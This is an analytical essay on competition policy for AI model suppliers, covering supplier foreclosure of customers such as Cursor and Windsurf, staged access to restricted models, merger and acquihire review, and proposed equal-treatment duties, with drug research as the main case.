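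A third form of discrimination can occur when an assistant chooses tools for the user, because its supplier can send requests to its own products even when others are better. This bias is most profitable when users cannot see how the assistant chose. If a general-purpose model becomes the usual way to reach specialist software for drug research, its developer could favour its own protein-design program over Chai's.

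Besanson argues that assuming a single supplier is a fair approximation for a customer that has built its product around one model. Assuming that rival firms are identical is a bigger simplification in the drug industry, since Merck has far more bargaining power than a ten-person biotechnology company.

Besanson's estimates for real companies deserve no weight. Besanson reports quality gaps of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI and calls them illustrative. But the gap cannot exceed the supplier's own quality, which is at most αm ÷ 4 when γ is 1, because S(1 − S) is never more than a quarter. With Besanson's inputs, that limit is 0.08 for Google and 0.09 for OpenAI, below the reported gaps. Solving the equations with the paper's standard fee term of 0.0375 gives neither company any reason to discriminate. This problem invalidates the ranking of companies but not the logic of the trade-off.

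### Withholding a better model

Besanson's extension to staged access uses two numbers. The tier gap τ is the fraction by which the model everybody can buy falls short of the restricted model's ability. If the restricted model scores 100 on a test and the other scores 80, τ is 0.2. The exclusivity κ is the share of paying customers without access to the better model. Raising either number helps the supplier only if the other is above zero. For Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at about 0.95.

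The proof counts the sales the supplier takes from excluded rivals but not the fees it loses if they leave. Those lost fees restrain the supplier in the main model, so the extension probably overstates the incentive to exclude where customers have good alternatives. The value of κ also depends on which customers it includes. It looks close to zero because anyone can buy Claude Fable, but it is much higher for a biologist whose questions Fable blocks.

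Besanson accepts that limiting a model to a few partners can leave society better off if wide release would do enough damage, even though the supplier also profits. A supplier can therefore have both a good reason and a self-interested one for the same restriction, and an outsider who sees only the list of partners cannot easily tell which reason led to it.

### When one owner is better

A merger between a model developer and a company that uses its model can also help consumers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study an AI developer, a company that adapts its model into an application, and a second developer that arrives later. Without a merger, the first developer's fee takes part of the revenue from each use, so the company invests less in the application. A merger removes the fee, but the merged company is committed to its own model, even if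 the second developer's would be cheaper to adapt.

The result depends on how much a company learns from using one model that it cannot apply to another. The table shows the quality of the application, using values from one of the paper's illustrations, where each unit of use brings in 5 and the developer can charge a fee of 2.5 or 0.5. It assumes that the merged company, like the separate one, plans its adaptation work one period at a time.

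| Learning specific to one model | First period, separate | First period, merged | Second period, separate | Second period, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 6.3 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Strong | 5.1 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 16.0 |

Without such learning, the separate company switches to the newcomer's model in the second period. That model is 2.5 times cheaper to adapt because the company can reuse what the first developer disclosed as well as what the newcomer provides. The merger doubles quality in the first period but more than halves it in the second, leaving users worse off overall. With strong learning, the merger makes users better off in both periods.

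Drug research is probably closer to the first row. A company's staff learn how to get good answers from a particular model, but the company's laboratory measurements are just as useful for training a different one. A merger would then help mainly by making access cheaper, which an AI developer could also do by offering a discount. Xu and colleagues' economic model has only one company making an application, so it leaves out the competitors that a merged firm might want to harm.

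### What happened to coding tools

Coding is the best place to look for suppliers shutting out their customers, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools that compete with their customers' products. The start-up Cursor launched its code editor in 2023. According to an employee's account in 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, Cursor's purchases once made up about 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's executives reportedly told Cursor that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major product. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor.

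Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave rival tools. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing capacity to other projects, which the company denied. To settle whether Claude Code gets better service, outsiders would have to regularly send identical requests through the channels that serve Claude Code and its rivals, then compare the answers.

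Cursor's main problem seems to have been price, which the formula for unequal service does not cover. Suppose a programmer's monthly tokens sell for $300 through the API and cost the supplier $120 to produce. If the supplier sells its own tool for a flat $200 a month, it makes $80, while a toolmaker that pays API rates loses $100 by matching the $200 price. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source Kimi K2.5* (2026) attributes Cursor's limited freedom to set prices to low-cost flat-rate plans from Anthropic and OpenAI. 鲍 also reports that Cursor was losing money on its sales before counting overheads.

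Cursor responded by building its own model. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting in January 2026, and in March the company released Composer 2, which it made by further training the open-weight Kimi K2.5. On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, at a much lower price. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the model as an attempt to keep pace with its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor also raised its own prices, and in July some companies moved to Claude Code. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that others moved to open-source tools that cut their coding bills by up to 97%.

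AI developers have cut customers off outright in at least two cases, and in both a competing AI developer was buying the customer. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a coding start-up, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. That cannot fully explain the cut, because Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have Claude 4 on the day of its launch while Windsurf did not, The American Bazaar reported. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI purchase fell through in July. Cognition, which makes Devin, then bought Windsurf and announced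 that its users again had full access to Claude, although Devin and Windsurf both competed with Claude Code.

The second case was Cursor itself, which Elon Musk's SpaceX bought for $60 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day, the longest notice its contract allowed. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Hart (2026) reports that one complaint was that Musk's AI company xAI had admitted using the outputs of OpenAI's models. The decision also helps OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, because it removes a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models (IDC, 2026).

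Truell said OpenAI's models made up only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, but if he was right, OpenAI gave up little in fees, which fits the formula. Cursor also already offered a replacement, Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

After OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep adding computing capacity for Cursor, as IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026) reported. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, so cutting off Cursor could have damaged a relationship it needed. IDC also thinks supplying Cursor helps Claude reach more programmers.

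Cursor's experience supports part of the theory. Suppliers do enter their customers' business and can seriously harm them, even without worsening the service. But Cursor, which had once brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue, was able to build a competitive model within months because a good open-weight one was available. It was then able to sell itself for $60 billion, though it gave up its independence partly because it needed SpaceX's computers.

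### Would it pay in drugs?

An AI developer with no drug on the market gains little from foreclosure, because its market share S is zero and so the sales term is zero. The AI also contributes less to a drug's success than to a coding tool's, so α is lower. The incentive could still become large if the developer later sells drugs, because margins on patented medicines are high.

Suppose an AI developer sells a medicine, and a competing one would cost it $200 million a year in profit for ten years. A customer starts a project on the same disease. At the success rates in Paul and colleagues' drug development model, the project has a 4.1% chance of reaching the market, and giving the customer a worse AI model might reduce this by a tenth, to 3.7%. The developer would gain 0.41% of $200 million, or about $0.8 million a year on average, starting 13.5 years later. Discounted at 11% a year, this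 is worth $1.2 million today.

The customer pays $4 million a year for the developer's models, and half of that is profit. Five years of this profit is worth about $7.4 million today. The developer therefore loses money by worsening the service if doing so raises the chance that the customer leaves by more than 16 percentage points. For a customer that pays $50 million a year, the threshold is 1.3 points.

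Foreclosure would become more profitable if AI became useful in planning trials, the part of drug development where it has so far achieved least. A drug entering phase 2 has a 22% chance of reaching the market and is 6.5 years from launch. If a worse model cut that chance by a tenth, the model developer would gain about $13 million. That is more than five years of profit from the small customer, so foreclosure would be profitable even if that customer were certain to leave. With the large customer, it would be profitable only if it raised the chance of the customer leaving by less than 14 percentage points. Small biotechnology companies are therefore most at risk.

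All these gains depend on the customer having no equally good alternative. If Claude got worse, a company that quickly switched to an OpenAI model as good as Claude had been would lose almost nothing. In biology, vetting would slow the switch.

A supplier would also have trouble harming just one customer. If one large drug company found it was getting deliberately worse answers, the others would have reason to leave as well. Customers would notice slow service or blocked requests quickly, but bad advice about a drug target would be much harder to detect, because most projects fail anyway and trial results arrive years later.

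The supplier also earns more when its customers compete hard. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a supplier that sells AI to two competing firms and has no rival product. Stronger competition over quality raises the supplier's profit and lowers the two firms' profits. Ten drug companies racing to treat the same disease would all pay for AI, although at most a few would succeed. If one of the ten were the AI developer itself, it would have to weigh the other nine's fees against the drug sales it might gain by shutting them out.

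Giving its own scientists a better model is a safer way for a developer to gain an advantage than worsening its customers' service, because customers see no change. In the worked example, most of the gap between the supplier and its rivals came from this self-preference. For drug companies, the head start that a developer's scientists get from unreleased models is therefore a more likely threat than deliberately worse service. That head start would matter most in a race to patent the same molecule, and much less in a trial that takes years.

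## What could competition policy do?

American, European and British competition law usually lets an AI developer give its own scientists a better model than its customers get, with some exceptions for firms that dominate their markets. Competition authorities have more power over mergers, because they can stop a merger before it does harm. Most of their work on AI so far has therefore concerned acquisitions, investments and the hiring of other firms' staff.

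### Inquiries so far

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff reported the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to the FTC's summary, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies were also building their own models. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its announcement that such partnerships could lock firms in, deprive start-ups of important inputs and reveal sensitive information. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, partly dissented.

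The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal if one firm gains "material influence" over another, the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law, according to the law firm Weil. The CMA began asking about Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. After 15 months, it decided that it could not review the partnership because Microsoft's influence had not grown into actual control, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that the CMA said its decision did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

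In a newer case, the US Department of Justice, which shares merger enforcement with the FTC, is examining Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. The department is considering whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of 29 October, it had not challenged the deal or publicly made the formal second request that begins an in-depth review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other suppliers. Whether it keeps that promise could matter to drug companies that run open-weight models to avoid depending on Anthropic or OpenAI.

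In Europe, the deal may be too small to review. The EU's merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the firms each have EU sales above €250 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million (Bologa 2026, in *AI Antitrust*). The European Commission faced the same problem in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai. It reviewed that purchase at Italy's request and cleared it, but Nvidia challenged its power to review it. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026.

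### Small acquisitions

The best evidence that small acquisitions can do harm comes from drug companies. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Buyers were about 23% less likely to continue developing a project if it overlapped with one of their own drugs, meaning that both treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. The difference was greatest when the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left, which is when a new competitor would cost it most.

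Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied, the buyer's aim was to end a competing project. In roughly a quarter of the acquisitions, the target's project overlapped with the buyer's own products. These overlapping deals were unusually common just below the size at which American law requires companies to report them.

One example is Questcor, which sold the hormone treatment Acthar for infantile spasms. It raised the price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, to keep it off the market, according to the FTC. Its successor, Mallinckrodt, paid $100 million to settle the case in 2017.

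An AI developer with no medicine on the market has no drug sales to protect, so Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine is unlikely to be a killer acquisition. The risk to competition would be greater if a developer bought a specialist such as Chai Discovery and stopped selling its software to other drug companies. An authority reviewing such a deal should therefore ask who will still have access to the product, as well as whether it will continue.

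Authorities could catch more of these deals by looking at the price. Germany has done this since 2017 for deals above €400 million, even if the company for sale has little revenue. A high price for a company with no sales suggests the buyer expects it to become important. The main argument against this is that investors fund many start-ups in the hope of selling them, so making them harder to sell could lead to fewer start-ups.

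The burden of reporting is modest, though, because American authorities normally have 30 days to decide whether to look further. In drugs, they can also dismiss most cases quickly by checking whether the two companies' projects overlap. This is harder with AI models. In an interview with MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, Ferguson said killer acquisitions are difficult to identify in AI because competition between language models is so strong. He said he would act on documents showing that a buyer meant to eliminate a threat.

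### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

A large company can get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI start-up Inflection, and many of its key employees, and agreed to pay $650 million to license Inflection's technology. Less than a year earlier, investors had valued Inflection at $4 billion. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Nvidia made one with the chip start-up Groq. By January 2026 no authority had undone any of the main deals of this kind, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

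American companies must report mergers above $133.9 million (Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026)), but they often take the view that hiring people and licensing technology is not a merger. The FTC began examining these deals in January. In March, the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for public comments on reporting rules, noting an increase in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act* (2026). Ferguson told MLex in June that the FTC now finds out about such deals earlier. Finding out early matters because the deals are hard to reverse once the staff have moved.

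The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warned that a reporting rule could cover many ordinary hiring and licensing deals. Ferguson also thinks a single definition is impossible, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Engineers should be free to change jobs, and a licence may get a struggling start-up's technology into use.

A narrow rule could still catch the clearest cases. For example, companies might have to report a deal if they pay a start-up or its owners more than $133.9 million and hire over half of its researchers within a year. The rule would not apply to a company that hired one star researcher. A start-up could not keep a reportable deal quiet, but the deal could go ahead unless it harmed competition.

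The law may already reach hiring deals. In 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring deal with Inflection as a merger, but cleared it. American law bans acquisitions whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, and NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, argues that this wording suits purchases of start-ups whose importance lies in the future. It cites a 2023 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, in which a federal appeals court accepted that cancer tests could form a market even though most were still in development. An authority could use the same approach for drug-design software or experimental medicines. It would still have to show what the start-up would probably have become, and many start-ups fail even without being acquired.

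### Making suppliers treat customers equally

Merger review would not have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut its access to Claude. American courts rarely force a firm to sell to its competitors, but EU law goes further. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant firm that had opened its platform to outside apps could be abusing its position by refusing a competitor's app, even if the competitor could survive without the platform. An API is also built for outsiders, but the rule covers only dominant firms, and with three strong suppliers it is unclear whether any AI developer is dominant.

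The European Commission has already used temporary orders to make Meta restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants, according to *AI agents* by the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority. The Autorité also wants the Commission to consider whether marketplaces that distribute AI models should fall under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms. Developers would then have a right to fair treatment on those marketplaces.

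Besanson proposes broader duties called Neutral Inference. "Inference" means running a trained model to get answers. A supplier covered by the proposal would have four duties:

1. It must not give its own products materially better service than similar customers get. It would publish figures on speed, errors and usage limits, and outsiders would test them.
2. If its assistant chooses tools for users, it must record which tools were available, which one the assistant chose and any commercial ties that affected the choice.
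3. It must offer similar customers fair terms and must not punish those that also use another supplier.
4. If it restricts a model to selected customers, it must explain why, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need and publish the conditions for wider release.

These duties would apply only if customers depend heavily on a supplier's model and would find it expensive to switch, the supplier competes with them in several kinds of product, and it has already been found to discriminate against them. The last condition is awkward because the supplier's service figures would help to show discrimination, but it would not have to publish them until discrimination had been found.

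Drug companies would probably get little protection, because they depend less on AI than coding toolmakers do and Anthropic does not yet sell a drug. Besanson's threshold for restricted models would also be hard to meet. The tier gap between the two models, multiplied by the share of customers excluded from the better one, must exceed 0.2. Based on the binding rates in Anthropic's protein-design study, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 is about 0.15, so the result would stay below 0.2 even if every customer had to use Opus.

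Equal-treatment duties could also discourage investment, since a developer that has to share every advantage has less reason to create one. Besanson accepts this and suggests tolerating differences of 10% to 15%, but chose the range by judgement. A supplier might also comply by making its own products worse, which would help nobody. Besanson's estimate that the duties would be worth $40 billion to $55 billion a year deserves no weight, because it relies on guesses about the loss per user and its figures for Google are inconsistent. Five billion users losing $12 each would lose $60 billion, not the $45 billion in Besanson's table.

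Equal quality would not have solved Cursor's main problem either, which was that its suppliers charged low flat rates for their own coding tools. Under EU law, a dominant firm may not charge so much for an input, relative to the price of its own finished product, that an equally efficient competitor would lose money. In 2009, the US Supreme Court largely rejected claims against this kind of pricing.

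### Detecting worse service

To check for discrimination, an authority would send the same request through the supplier's own product and its API at the same time. It would repeat this for months, in different regions and at different price levels, so that it did not mistake a temporary shortage of computers for a policy. The comparison is never perfect, since the supplier's product may add hidden instructions or a search tool. Besanson suggests matching these features on both sides where possible, while still counting any tool that the supplier unfairly keeps from its rivals.

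| Concern | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or less reliable service | Typical and worst response times, errors and usage limits in each channel | Large customers may have paid for better service |
| Biased choice of tools | How often an assistant picks its supplier's tool when another is better | Someone has to decide which tool is better |
| A better model for some customers | Scores on the same tasks for partners, other customers and the supplier's own staff | The supplier must give testers access to the restricted model |
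| Customers unable to leave | Contract lengths, and how many customers leave after terms get worse | Customers may leave for other reasons |

The French authority has already tried something similar. According to PPC Land (2026), it built its own AI agents and asked them 550 shopping questions to learn how such agents choose and cite their sources.

Testing is cheap for coding but impractical for much of drug research. Suppose a supplier secretly lets its API's success rate on coding tasks fall from 85% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold, an authority would need to run about 900 tasks in each channel, which would cost $18,000 at $10 a task. Detecting the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 in protein design would take about 1,700 laboratory-tested designs from each, or 3,400 in all, compared with 1,320 in Anthropic's whole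 study.

If worse advice about drug targets cut success in phase 2 by a tenth, from 34% to 30.6%, an authority would need about 3,000 trials in each group to detect the difference, so it could never run that test. It would have to rely instead on the supplier's records, such as which model version served which customers and when the supplier's own scientists began using each new model. The FTC could demand these records with the same kind of order it used to study the partnerships. Earlier access to new models is the most likely form of advantage, and it is easy to measure by comparing the date a supplier's drug researchers got a model with the date customers did.

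### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A rule of equal access could be dangerous. If an authority forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to every biotechnology company that asked, it would make it easier for someone to get help with a biological weapon by setting up a company. But a supplier that wanted to keep its best model from competitors would also cite safety as its reason.

Besanson would accept a restriction as a safety measure if the supplier met the conditions in the fourth duty. Project Glasswing passes in Besanson's view because Anthropic stated its reasons, admitted competitors and committed to wider release once it had safeguards. A supplier can write a convincing explanation for almost anything, however, so an authority should look mainly at what it does:

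- Does it hold its own staff to the same standard? Anthropic can supervise its own biologists more closely than Merck's, so a difference may be reasonable. But it should then offer Merck access under equally close supervision.
- Does the restriction match the danger? It is easier to justify blocking questions about making a virus more contagious than questions about blood-pressure pills. A broad block may be honest if the supplier cannot yet tell the two apart, but it should shrink as the filters improve.
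- Do competitors wait longer for approval, or fail more often, than similar applicants that do not compete with the supplier?

Competition officials know little about biological weapons, so they may defer to the supplier on which customers are safe. One solution is for a health or security agency to decide instead, much as American agencies approve laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The supplier would have to serve approved customers on equal terms. This would take the decision away from a company that may compete with its customers, but it would give a government more power over who can do research. European drug companies might not welcome that power after American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5.

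Developers could instead agree on common vetting rules. Competitors that jointly decide whom to refuse risk breaking competition law, and officials are wary of loosening it. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Shared vetting rules are much narrower than a joint slowdown, and developers could submit them to the Department of Justice, which can say in advance whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

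### Exclusive data deals

A company can also gain an advantage by getting data that its competitors cannot. In 2018 GSK invested $300 million in the genetic-testing company 23andMe and became its only partner in finding drug targets for four years, with an option for a fifth. In 2023, after the exclusive period ended, GSK paid $20 million for a one-year, non-exclusive licence.

Competition law judges exclusive contracts largely by how much of a market they tie up and for how long. EU rules generally permit them if neither side has more than 30% of its market. That test works poorly for medical data, because a hospital group might hold 2% of a country's patient records but the only large collection for one rare disease.

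A ban on exclusivity would go too far, because few companies would pay for experiments if competitors got the results at the same time. A time limit keeps much of the incentive to pay. Four drug companies together paid £100 million towards sequencing the genomes of UK Biobank's half a million volunteers in return for nine months of exclusive access, after which other approved researchers could use the data. Lilly's exclusive right to the model that Chai trains on Lilly's own data needs no such limit, because competitors never had those data.

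Contracts that prevent a drug company from giving its data to a second AI supplier are more worrying, because they make it harder to switch suppliers. An authority could ban such clauses and require suppliers to return a customer's data at the end of a contract. The EU's Data Act already obliges cloud providers to help customers switch, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. It is less clear whether customers could take custom models with them.

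### Public computing and open models

Governments can also give companies more alternatives. Beijing's city government commits 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million, to subsidising computing for large AI models. In Qian and colleagues' economic model, subsidies like this help consumers only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Policies that increase price competition work better when those costs are high, but they hurt consumers when costs are low, because companies that earn less from a better product invest less in adapting the AI. Policies that strengthen competition over quality always help consumers in the model. Drug regulators already make companies prove the quality of their drugs, but drug companies have no comparable test for choosing an AI supplier. A public benchmark of drug-research tasks could help them compare suppliers.

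Public money would achieve more if spent on data than on a frontier model, because developing such a model costs far more than a single training run. Chai and Boltz's founders matched AlphaFold 3 quickly partly because they had the same publicly funded data, the Protein Data Bank. In 2025 the British government put £8 million into OpenBind, a project to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins and publish the results. Marciniak argues that universities also need enough computing power to check AI companies' claims independently. A competition authority testing for worse service would need experts who can make such checks.

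Support for open-weight models would reduce dependence on the leading suppliers, especially if Congress adopted House Republicans' proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Such support would also make the safety problem worse, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. For biology, a government could run a capable model on public computers and let approved scientists use it without releasing the weights. A model like Mistral's Large 4 needs two servers, which would cost a government little, though serving thousands of scientists would take many more.
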